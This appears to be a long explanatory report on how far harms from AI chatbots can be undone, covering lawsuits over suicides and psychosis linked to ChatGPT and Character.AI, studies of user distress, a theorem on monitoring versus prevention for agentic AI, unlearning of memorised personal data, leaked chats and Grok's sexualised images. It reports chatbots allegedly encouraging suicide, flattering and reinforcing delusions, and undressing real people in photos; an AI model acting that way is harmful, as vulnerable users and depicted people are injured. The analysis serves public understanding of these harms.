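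Most of the delay may come from finding the fault. If the developer needs 20 days to find it and one day to roll the model back, cutting the rollback to an hour would spare about seven people, while finding the fault in ten days would spare about 71. Fast repair tools therefore help much less if the developer has no way of hearing from the people who are hurt.

The calculation gets worse if the developer learns of the fault through injuries. Suppose it acts after ten reports, and one injury in ten is reported. It will then act after about 100 injuries, however common the fault is. That takes two weeks at 50 injuries a week, and a day and a half at 500 a week. Just as many people are hurt in the second case, even though the developer responds much faster.

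The formula also assumes that injuries stop when the fix arrives. But injuries would continue if some users were still following advice from the week before, so the table's figures are too low for harms that develop slowly.

### When only prevention works

If a harmful act is complete as soon as it begins, a developer may have no time to react. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove that under certain assumptions neither review nor reversal can replace prevention in such cases. Nagaraj and Lee work in the US Federal Reserve system, but their paper is preliminary and gives only their own views.

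Their model gives an institution three controls. Review blocks suspicious actions, and reversal undoes actions or limits how far their effects reach. Prevention takes away the agent's ability to act, for instance by withdrawing its permission to make payments. The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- Total harm is a sum of separate parts, and controls reduce each part by a definite fraction.
- Review and reversal can shrink recoverable harm towards nothing.
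- Only prevention reduces irreversible harm, and each irreversible event costs at least some amount θ (theta).
- The institution judges its risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, and takes the most damaging of a finite list of possible attackers.

Let p be the highest probability, across those attackers, that one session with the agent ends in an irreversible event. Let τ (tau) mark where the worst cases begin, so that τ = 0.99 means the worst 1 per cent of sessions. Without prevention, the expected shortfall can't fall below

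θ × min{1, p ÷ (1 − τ)},

whatever the institution spends on review and reversal. If this floor is higher than the loss the institution is willing to accept, some prevention is necessary.

The paper's example sets θ at $50,000 and p at about 0.6 per cent. Irreversible events then make up about 60 per cent of the worst 1 per cent of sessions, so the average loss in those sessions is at least about 60 per cent of $50,000. Nagaraj and Lee calculate this minimum as $29,708, while the tolerated loss is $2,500. In their solution, the cheapest acceptable design makes about 99 per cent of the catastrophic actions impossible. They chose these numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from any real system.

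The result depends mostly on the third assumption, that review cannot stop an irreversible act. Given that assumption, it is unsurprising that more review doesn't help. The theorem adds a test that a designer can apply before building anything. Nagaraj and Lee concede that the result is "not a universal law". If review blocks the irreversible action with probability q, the floor falls to 1 − q times its original size. With their figures, review that stopped about 92 per cent of such actions would lower the floor to $2,500, and the theorem would no longer rule out relying on review.

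A later chapter of the paper models the same question over time. In this model, the irreversible act is instantaneous, and its rate Λ (lambda) depends only on which actions the agent can take. The probability of at least one such act in a period T is 1 − e^(−ΛT), regardless of the number of monitors. With a made-up rate of one per cent a week, the probability over a year is about 41 per cent. Doubling the number of monitors does not change this, but removing half of the dangerous actions lowers it to about 23 per cent, if the actions are equally likely.

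Monitoring starts to help if the act takes time to become final, especially if that time is longer than it takes to notice the problem and respond. A bank creates such a delay on purpose when it holds large transfers for a day. Nagaraj and Lee count this kind of built-in delay as prevention, so their claim that only prevention works is broader than it first sounds.

Monitoring may still prevent injury when a chatbot only gives advice, because a person has to act on the advice before anyone is hurt. The man who ate the death cap might have taken an hour to do so, so a filter that blocked the answer could have saved him, but a review the next morning would have been too late. The taper that Wan's parents describe lasted more than three weeks, and she repeatedly voiced her worries. If their account is right, someone had time to intervene, and the theorem gives no reason to think that intervention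 would have failed.

A patch is still useful despite the theorem. Withdrawing a model after one injury can prevent the next, although it can't help the person already injured. But prevention is harder to guarantee for a chatbot than for a payment agent. A company can take away an agent's access to a bank account, but it can't take away the words a chatbot uses to give harmful advice, because good advice uses the same words. A model that has learned to refuse may still give harmful advice in a long conversation.

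Wan's parents still want a strict limit. They point out that the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rulebook for model behaviour, forbids reproducing copyrighted text whatever the user says, but gives less authority to its guidance against regulated medical advice. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their allegation that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence. A narrow rule against planning the withdrawal of antiseizure drugs would deprive other users of little useful help, because patients should make that change with a doctor anyway. A ban on all guidance about prescriptions would deprive them of much more. IBTimes UK cites OpenAI's figure of more than 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week, and some of them need to know that two of their medicines are dangerous together.

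## Did chatbots cause the deaths and mental illness linked to them, and what can be undone?

Nobody can undo a death, but it counts as a harm done by a chatbot only to the extent that the chatbot contributed to it. Several families say chatbots contributed to their children's suicides, and the companies have denied it or settled. None of the lawsuits discussed here had produced a reported trial verdict on that claim by early December 2026.

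Whether a chatbot contributed depends partly on what one compares it with. Suppose a depressed man talks to a chatbot every night, and it listens kindly but never suggests that he get help. If he would otherwise have talked to nobody, the chatbot may have left him no worse off, yet a better one might have saved him. Suicide rarely has a single cause, so a chatbot may have contributed even if the person was already ill. But evidence that it gave a terrible answer doesn't show that a better one would have kept the person alive.

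### Garcia and Raine

Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued Character.AI in October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide in February 2024, when he was 14. She said he had spent months in an emotional and sexual relationship with one of the company's chatbots, according to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*. Garcia alleged that the relationship made him withdraw from his family, and that the platform did not respond adequately when he began to express thoughts of self-harm, as Duffy (2026) reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*.

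In May 2025 a federal judge let her claims of defective design and failure to warn go ahead. Lawyers disagree about how much the judge decided. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the court treated the chatbot as a product, which matters because product liability law traditionally doesn't cover services. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says that whether it was a product remained an open question. The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because a judge at that stage assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they would give her a legal claim. The court did not find that the design was defective or that it caused Sewell's death.

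In January 2026, Character.AI, its two founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and the plaintiffs in four other cases, on undisclosed terms. The agreement is poor evidence about causation, because companies settle weak claims that would be expensive or embarrassing to fight as well as claims they expect to lose. Character.AI had ended open-ended chats for under-18s before the settlement. It went bankrupt in October 2026, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). A developer may therefore change its product and still fail as a business.

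In its answer to Adam Raine's parents, OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused their son's death. Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon began to tell it about suicidal thoughts, according to Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. His parents allege that it encouraged him and gave him detailed instructions. OpenAI says that Adam misused the product, since its terms forbid users to seek advice about suicide. It also says he told ChatGPT that he had first had suicidal thoughts at 11, that people he trusted had ignored his appeals for help, and that a higher dose of medication had worsened his depression. OpenAI accuses the parents of quoting the chats selectively, but the logs it cites are under seal, so outsiders can't check its version either.

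The argument about misuse concerns responsibility more than causation, because ChatGPT's answers could have contributed to Adam's death whether or not he broke the terms of service. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". Adam's history is more relevant to causation, because it makes it more likely that he would have been in danger without ChatGPT. But most people who have suicidal thoughts don't die by suicide, and suicidal thoughts that began five years earlier don't explain why he died in April 2025. His history may also have made a bad answer more dangerous to him. A jury could learn from the logs what ChatGPT told him and when, but it would still have to infer what he would have done if ChatGPT had answered differently.

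### The coordinated cases and the suits of October 2026

In early 2026, Judge Stephen M. Murphy agreed to coordinate Raine with 11 other California cases against OpenAI and put all 12 on hold until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). MLex describes all 12 as wrongful death lawsuits, but the lawyers' motion covered eight of them and listed only five as wrongful-death claims, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The five people who died were between 16 and 48, and two were minors. Coordination lets one judge handle the questions that the cases share, but several of those questions were still unsettled as of May, according to National Law Review. They include whether the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes and whether the usual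 test for a defective design can apply to a language model.

The order that coordinated the cases, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), also lists a suit by First County Bank, the executor for Suzanne Adams. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The lawyers say ChatGPT had confirmed his delusion that she was spying on him. Soelberg's estate sued separately in federal court, and OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss that suit because the bank's concerned the same events.

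Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. He reasoned that whether the model caused Adams's death and whether it caused Soelberg's suicide are not necessarily the same question, even though the two cases share key facts. The ruling was procedural, and he decided neither question. In its own complaint, the estate mentions a divorce and a struggle with alcohol, and describes Soelberg as "more than ready to believe" in the delusional world that ChatGPT allegedly expanded. The estate could still be right that the deaths would not have happened without ChatGPT, but Soelberg's vulnerability makes that harder to prove.

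On 14 October 2026 the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more suits in San Francisco, which they expect to join the coordinated cases, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide on 22 April. According to his parents' account in LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), he had asked ChatGPT only occasional questions for nearly three years, about subjects such as homework and hiking routes. In January he began to discuss Stoic philosophy with it, and they allege that over the next three months it drew him towards nihilism and reinforced troubling ideas about life and death. They say that on 30 March he asked it directly about ending his life, and that it alerted neither them nor the authorities.

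Mathias's family says he had no history of mental illness, so OpenAI could not easily answer as it did in Raine. The family also says police found no conflict at home and named his conversations with the chatbot as a contributing factor. If the police report matches the family's account, some other explanations become less likely. But many people who die by suicide have no known psychiatric diagnosis, and teenagers often hide distress from everyone around them. Police are also better able to establish how someone died than to estimate what that person would have done without a particular influence.

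He died 23 days after he asked ChatGPT the question. His mother says she was asleep in the same house when he asked it. A warning would have given her time to talk to him and find a doctor. Nobody can know whether that would have saved him, but the family can complain that ChatGPT failed to help him even if it did not give him the idea.

Other plaintiffs say ChatGPT helped its users attack other people. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* that OpenAI asked a Florida federal court in November to dismiss suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which a gunman killed two people. The company argued that the law does not recognise such claims. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* that, in suits over a mass shooting in Canada, OpenAI argues it does not share a psychotherapist's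 duty to warn the authorities about credible threats. A court could accept either argument without deciding what ChatGPT contributed to the shootings.

One of the October suits concerns a murder plot that may not have existed. James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that prosecutors charged her in 2025 but dropped the case this April for lack of evidence. Gates will probably have to prove that the plot existed before he can show that ChatGPT contributed to it.

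### The suits by ten states

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It accuses the company and Altman of concealing serious risks and marketing ChatGPT to children despite internal warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). Later that month, Florida asked for a temporary injunction that would, among other things, stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in the state (WLRN, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI responded by pointing to its recent decision to pause training of its most capable models, which has little to do with whether children should use the existing ones.

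Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. The states cite encouragement of suicide, violence and delusions, and dangerous medical advice, as examples of harm. Stanciuc (2026), in *'OpenAI is hurting kids'*, reports that they also accuse OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and want penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works. Oregon followed on 17 November with a claim for $2.035 billion, according to Duncan (2026) in *AG Rayfield Launches "Keeping Kids Safe" Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*.

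A state can win a consumer protection case by showing that a company misled the public, without proving that the product caused any particular death. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said no specific incident in Oregon had led him to sue, according to KLCC's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). Victories for the states would therefore not show that the Raines or the Habibs are right about causation. Causation could still come up when a court decides damages or the nuisance claims, but the evidence would probably concern residents in general.

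OpenAI says that it has safeguards for teenagers and requires a parent's permission for users under 18. Oregon's lawyers reply that the company often fails to confirm the permission and that users can easily get around the safeguards. OpenAI also says that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it, according to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. Those figures may well describe the typical teenager, but a low average can include some very heavy users. If 99 teenagers spend ten minutes a day on ChatGPT and one spends eight hours, the average is 14.7 minutes. Time may also be a poor guide to danger, since Mathias's parents say that he had not been using ChatGPT excessively.

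### How common distress is among users

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which OpenAI published in October 2025, estimates that in a given week about 0.07 per cent of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15 per cent have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI claimed about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the percentages correspond to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

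These estimates measure what share of users reveal distress to ChatGPT, not what caused the distress. Because these cases are so rare, small changes in measurement can greatly alter the estimates, as OpenAI acknowledged. Suppose 0.07 per cent of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and the detection system catches all of them but also wrongly flags 0.07 per cent of everybody else. About half of its flags would then be wrong, even though it classifies more than 99.9 per cent of users correctly.

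ChatGPT has so many users that some tragedies will follow conversations with it by coincidence. The global suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year, according to the World Health Organization. At that rate, there would be about 72,000 suicides a year among 800 million users, or nearly 1,400 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect. Some of those people would have told ChatGPT how they felt, so a lawsuit can follow a death that it did nothing to cause. But if ChatGPT increased suicides among these users by one per cent, there would be 720 more deaths a year, which would be very hard to detect in national statistics.

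OpenAI could learn more from records it already has. Its sycophantic update of April 2025 reached some users a day before others, and the company withdrew it a few days later. Researchers could check whether signs of mania or delusion increased first among the users who got the update first, and whether those signs declined after the rollback. This comparison would be better evidence of causation than a weekly percentage, but it would not be conclusive, because delusions often take longer than a few days to develop, and a flattering model might lead people to reveal more without making them more ill.

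### Clinical and observational studies

Psychiatric records can show that clinicians suspected chatbot use was making a patient worse. In *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness*, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients whom chatbot use appeared to have harmed, most commonly by worsening delusions. They also found patients who had used chatbots constructively, for instance to understand their symptoms.

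Dividing 38 by 54,000 would not give the risk. Clinicians don't routinely ask about chatbots or write down the answer, so the search probably missed cases. On the other hand, a note that a patient talked to a chatbot about a delusion doesn't show that the chatbot strengthened it. People with paranoid or grandiose beliefs have long found support for them in television broadcasts and strangers' remarks. Unlike a television, a chatbot replies to the particular belief and may agree with it, which is a plausible mechanism for strengthening a delusion but not a measured effect.

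Surveys reach many more people, but have trouble showing what causes what. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 20,000 people and found that daily users had about 30 per cent higher odds of at least moderate depression. Frequent use might deepen depression, or depressed people might turn to chatbots because they are lonely or can't sleep. Unemployment could also lead to both frequent use and depression. A survey that questions each person once can't distinguish between these explanations.

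An experiment can separate cause from correlation, but only for whatever the researchers assign at random. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text or with one of two kinds of voice, and to have different kinds of conversation. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. Researchers at OpenAI took part in the study, which doesn't make a result unfavourable to the company less credible. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the link is a correlation. As in the survey, heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonelier people may have used the chatbot more.

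### A trial in which a chatbot reduced symptoms

The best-known trial of a language model chatbot as a treatment had a favourable result. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) studied Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College. They randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder, to use Therabot for four weeks or join a waiting list. Among participants with depression, average scores on a standard questionnaire fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. By week eight, they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points.

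The trial's estimate of Therabot's effect is the 3.5-point difference at four weeks. The other 2.6 points of improvement would probably have come without it, since people often enrol in a trial when they feel particularly bad and then improve. A waiting list is also a weak comparison, because the people on it know they are getting nothing while those in the other group expect to feel better. The trial therefore can't show whether Therabot works as well as a human therapist, or even much better than regular attention.

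This result and the lawsuits concern different products, so they shouldn't be compared directly. The researchers trained Therabot on therapeutic conversations, whereas OpenAI made ChatGPT for general use. The trial also excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, who resemble many of the people in the lawsuits. Staff read the conversations and stepped in 15 times over a participant's safety and 13 times to correct an inappropriate answer. The trial shows that a language model can reduce symptoms under those conditions, but it can't rule out rare severe harm. Only 106 people used Therabot, so a harm that affects one user in 10,000 would most likely not have appeared.

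If general chatbots also relieve some people's distress, withdrawing them could lead to deaths. A person who can't afford therapy may have nobody else to talk to at night. This possibility is a reason not to ban them, but it doesn't justify a design that worsens other users' mental health, particularly if the developer could remove the danger and keep the benefit.

### From a population to one death

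Even a perfect study of a million users would not show whether a chatbot caused one person's death. Suppose that heavy users of a chatbot die by suicide 1.2 times as often as they would without it. Out of every 120 deaths among them, 100 would have happened anyway and 20 would not. If nothing distinguishes the 20, the probability that the chatbot caused any given one of the 120 deaths is

(RR − 1) ÷ RR = 0.2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 17 per cent,

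where RR is the relative risk, here 1.2. A civil court normally asks whether a claim is more likely true than not, and statistics alone would meet that standard only if the relative risk were above 2. In this example all 120 families would lose if they relied on the statistics, although 20 of them would be right.

The formula assumes that the chatbot never prevents a suicide. If it prevented ten of the original 100 deaths and caused 30 others, the total would still be 120, but the probability that it caused any given death would be 30 ÷ 120, or 25 per cent. A relative risk close to 1 could even result from many deaths caused and an equal number prevented. So if the benefits that chatbots' defenders cite are real, a given population figure is compatible with more deaths caused by chatbots.

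Evidence about an individual can raise or lower the probability that a chatbot caused the harm. Logs might show that someone's mood collapsed before they first used the chatbot, or that they dropped plans to see a doctor after it told them to. OpenAI's account of Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts and the Habibs' account of their son's good health are both meant as such evidence. The Wan family has an unusually detailed record of the weeks before their relative's death, but the medical cause in that case is different.

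### Recovery from psychosis, depression and loss

Developers can measure improvement in a model fairly easily. In the same October 2025 publication, OpenAI reported that an updated version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 91 per cent of its difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 per cent. Experts who rated the answers agreed with one another only about three-quarters of the time, so what counts as a good answer is somewhat uncertain. The tests also don't track what happens to the people who read a model's answers.

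The clearest evidence about patients so far comes from individual case reports. In *"You're Not Crazy"*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. The chatbot had encouraged the belief, but she was also short of sleep and taking a prescribed stimulant. Her delusions resolved after she was hospitalised and took antipsychotics. The psychosis returned three months later, after she had stopped the antipsychotics, restarted the stimulant and continued to use chatbots intensively, and she was briefly hospitalised again.

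Her first recovery shows that such an episode can respond to ordinary treatment. But before the relapse she had stopped one drug, restarted another and kept using chatbots intensively, so the case can't show which of these mattered most. A patch that made the model less encouraging might have helped protect her after the first episode, but it would not have treated that episode.

The long-term outlook for psychosis in general is mixed. *Remission and recovery from first-episode psychosis in adults* (Lally, Ajnakina and colleagues, 2017) combined the results of long-term studies. About 58 per cent of patients were in remission after an average of five and a half years, but only about 38 per cent met the stricter standard of recovery after an average of seven. Recovery usually required functioning well in work or social life as well as having few symptoms. The difference matters for the people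 harmed, because someone who has stopped hearing voices may still be unable to hold a job.

Those figures include many people with schizophrenia, so they may be too pessimistic for someone whose delusions appeared suddenly during a few weeks of intense chatbot use. But an illness with an obvious trigger can still last. *Transition of Substance-Induced, Brief, and Atypical Psychoses to Schizophrenia* (Murrie, Lappin and colleagues, 2020) found that about a quarter of people with a psychosis attributed to drugs later received a diagnosis of schizophrenia. The drug may have caused a lasting illness in some of them and only brought forward an illness that was already developing in others. Doctors and courts would face the same uncertainty about psychosis that follows chatbot use. If the chatbot brought an illness forward by two years, the patient lost two years of health because of it, but perhaps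 not a lifetime's worth.

Depression also often improves with treatment, though how often is disputed. STAR*D, a US study, offered about 4,000 outpatients up to four successive treatments. Its original estimate was that 67 per cent would reach remission if everyone stayed in treatment. Pigott and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2023 according to the study's original plan and found 35 per cent. Even by the higher estimate, a third of patients would not reach remission. Most people who survive a suicide attempt do not later die by suicide, but an attempt can leave permanent injuries.

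Two of the October plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis. Hill had wanted to communicate with a loved one who had died, and Works had wanted a reliable source of information. Their lawyers describe both as "on the path to recovery" but with scars that "may never heal" (Tech Justice Law, 2026). The description is plausible, but the lawyers have a reason to emphasise lasting injuries, which bring higher damages than temporary ones. Medical records and a later examination would be better evidence. To learn how often people recover, researchers would need to enrol patients when they first seek care after intensive chatbot use, follow them for several years, and compare them with similar patients who had not used chatbots.

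Some losses can outlast the illness. During a manic episode, a person may spend their savings, resign from work or say things their partner never forgets. Carroll (2026), in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*, reports on a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking and behaviour before he tried to take his own life. Medication could return his mood to normal but not restore what he lost while he was manic. A parent who loses custody during a psychotic episode may regain it after treatment, but not the months they missed with their child. Someone who resigned will seldom get their job back once the employer has filled it.

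People other than the ill user may also need to recover. In April 2026 a woman in California sued OpenAI, saying that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and that he had used it to harass her. He had recently left a mental health facility. A judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order might have protected her from further messages written with ChatGPT's help, but it couldn't stop him from using another chatbot. It also couldn't make her feel as safe as she did before, and she might still be afraid of him even if he recovered fully.

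Bereaved parents can also recover in part. Most bereaved people adapt over time, but about one in ten bereaved adults develops prolonged grief that disrupts daily life, and the risk is higher after a sudden or violent death. Therapy can relieve prolonged grief. The Habibs have asked for restrictions on children's access to ChatGPT until an independent party verifies that it is safe. Those restrictions could protect other families whether or not a court finds that ChatGPT caused their son's death.

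## Can leaked personal data and fabricated sexual images be called back?

After a leak, a person no longer controls who has their information. They regain that control only if everyone else with a copy deletes it, or if the information stops being useful. The company responsible can usually delete its own copy, sometimes within hours, but how much that helps depends on who copied the information before then.

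### Data that a model has memorised

Language models mostly learn general patterns from their training text, but they also memorise some passages word for word and can later repeat them. Researchers showed that GPT-2 reproduced people's contact details. According to *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), models are more likely to repeat text that is unusual or appears many times in the training data. Larger models and longer prompts also raise the risk.

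Suppose a clinic accidentally publishes a list of patients, and a developer's software collects the page for training before the clinic notices. The clinic can delete the page and the developer can remove its copy from the training data, but neither step changes a model that has already been trained on it.

Language models may leak personal data from their training text less often than early tests suggested. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three older open models on email addresses and phone numbers from their training data, in 32 languages. Given the text that came just before each item, the largest model completed 1.08 per cent of the email addresses and 0.23 per cent of the phone numbers. For many of the phone numbers it completed, the prompt already contained most of the digits, for instance in a fax number that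 differed only at the end. Without such clues, the success rate fell almost to zero.

The result may not hold for today's much larger commercial models. Even a very low rate can affect many people. If a model trained on ten million phone numbers could repeat one in 10,000 of them, it would expose 1,000 people.

A chatbot can also give out a real phone number without having memorised it. In *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, Novak describes how ChatGPT gave him his own number and a former address. It had apparently searched the web and found them in a PDF of a records request he sent to the US Federal Trade Commission in 2016. This kind of exposure is easier to stop, because a chatbot can't find a document online once every site has removed it. But other sites often have the same details. *Dear Chatbots, Don't Fuel Data Broker-Driven Doxxing*, from the Electronic Privacy Information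 Center, describes a test in which Google's Gemini declined to provide a home address but then listed several people-search websites that might have it.

### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning methods try to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. Interest in them grew partly because of Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right, with exceptions, to make companies erase their personal data. Whether that right extends to models trained on the data is still in dispute, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024).

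The most reliable way to remove the data's influence is to delete the data from the training set and train a new model from scratch. But retraining a large model can be prohibitively expensive, even if the developer handles many requests at once. The developer also has to find every copy of the data and decide what each request covers, for example whether a request to remove someone's photos includes other people's photos that show that person in the background.

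Approximate removal adjusts the existing model to resemble one retrained without the data. Some of these methods come with a mathematical proof that the two models are similar, but the guarantee is usually probabilistic, and researchers developed nearly all of them for systems simpler than language models, such as image classifiers.

Developers can use an output filter or further training to suppress answers that contain the unwanted information, instead of trying to remove the data's influence from the model.

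Bogen and colleagues argue that removing data from a model and suppressing its outputs are different aims, and that achieving one doesn't guarantee the other. A filter leaves the data's influence in the model, which matters if the law requires removal or if someone obtains the model without the filter. Retraining without the data removes that influence, but the new model may still reveal the same information. If a developer removes a man's medical records and retrains, and a user then tells the model his age and address, it may correctly infer his illness from the records of similar people. A filter can also conflict with a request for erasure, because the developer may have to keep a woman's address on a list to recognise and block it.

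Recent experiments support the distinction. For *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, blood type, postcode and social insurance number. They trained models to repeat these details perfectly, then tried to make them forget some of the details using five methods of further training. After one method, the model answered questions about the chosen postcodes with nonsense and seemed to have forgotten them completely. But the researchers recovered up to 97 per cent of those postcodes from the probabilities the model gave to possible answers. Another method taught the model to decline to answer. By the researchers' measure, it had erased 82 per cent of the information about years of birth, but only 3 per cent once they accounted for the refusals.

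For comparison, they trained a model without the chosen facts. The same techniques recovered no more from it than guessing would. Retraining had kept the information out, while most of the less compute-intensive methods had largely hidden it. Bogen and colleagues would probably have expected this, because they classify most further training of this kind as suppression.

The 97 per cent figure comes from a small test of five people's postcodes, with four questions about each. The researchers deliberately made the models memorise the data and had full access to the models' inner workings. Members of the public who use ChatGPT don't have that access, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model does, and can keep the version from before the unlearning.

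*SoK* (2026), a review that also ran experiments, mostly on image classifiers, found that small changes to a model's parameters could bring back what some methods had apparently removed. *Cascade* (2026) presents a newer method that left less text recoverable than the other practical methods in its tests, though still some. One rival method scored zero for exact recovery, but the model's answers still overlapped noticeably with the text it was supposed to have forgotten, so the score exaggerated the method's success. For personal data, partial recovery may be enough, because a caller who has all but the last digit of a phone number has only ten numbers to try.

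Retraining a model to remove some people's personal data can expose other people's. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) found that after researchers removed some people's email addresses and retrained a model, they could sometimes extract other people's addresses that they had not extracted before. A developer that honours one person's removal request would therefore need to test whether the new model leaks anyone else's data.

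### Conversations that strangers could read

A fault in the product can expose conversations. In March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other users' conversations. OpenAI took the service offline and fixed the bug. It said that some payment details of about 1.2 per cent of the subscribers active during a nine-hour period might also have been visible to others. The leak was about as containable as one can be, because each detail was visible only briefly, probably to very few strangers, and no search engine had copied it. Most of the people affected probably suffered no lasting harm.

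The exposure that became public in 2025 was harder to contain. ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini let users create a public link to a conversation, and search engines had indexed many of those pages. After a public outcry, the companies began having the links removed from search results. Users can also delete a link, and the company can take down the page. But web archives had saved some conversations, and only the archives could delete those copies. Users and companies also can't delete copies that strangers have saved privately.

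For *Chatbot Confessions* (2026), Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues collected 102,627 such conversations in August 2025. They analysed 100,342 and found that 8,131 (about 8 per cent) posed a privacy risk. Most of the disclosures identified the user or revealed a location, while health information and login data such as access tokens each made up about 3 per cent. These figures are rough, because the researchers used a language model to find the disclosures, and it was right in only 77.5 per cent of the cases experts checked. In longer conversations, 60 per cent of the disclosures came in the last quarter, so someone who shares a chat for its useful first answer may forget what they revealed at the end. The researchers also had to copy the conversations to study them, though they replaced identifiers such as email addresses with coded placeholders.

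The person's options depend on the kind of information. An access token is a code that lets software into an account. Its owner can cancel it in minutes, which makes every copy useless, including copies the owner doesn't know about. A phone number is harder to change. Moving house makes a leaked address out of date, as it had in Novak's case, but moving is a heavy burden for a woman hiding from a violent former partner, who needs to read the address only once to find her.

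A diagnosis can't be cancelled or replaced. If a leaked conversation reveals that a man has HIV, deleting the page limits how many more people find out, but an employer who has already read it will remember. The employer may turn him down for a job, and he may never learn why. He could complain about discrimination if he knew, but people whose data leaks often lack the evidence they would need.

### The Grok images

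Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which is built into his social network X. On 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature that could alter photographs of real people, including by removing their clothes or putting them in sexual poses. Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026 and added technical limits on undressing people on 14 January, 16 days after launch. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* says the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people in photographs after that.

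The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made in the first 11 days. It classified 12,995 of them, or 65 per cent, as sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* also reports a New York Times estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or 200,000 a day. CCDH's estimate for women is close to that, at almost 2 million images, or about 180,000 a day.

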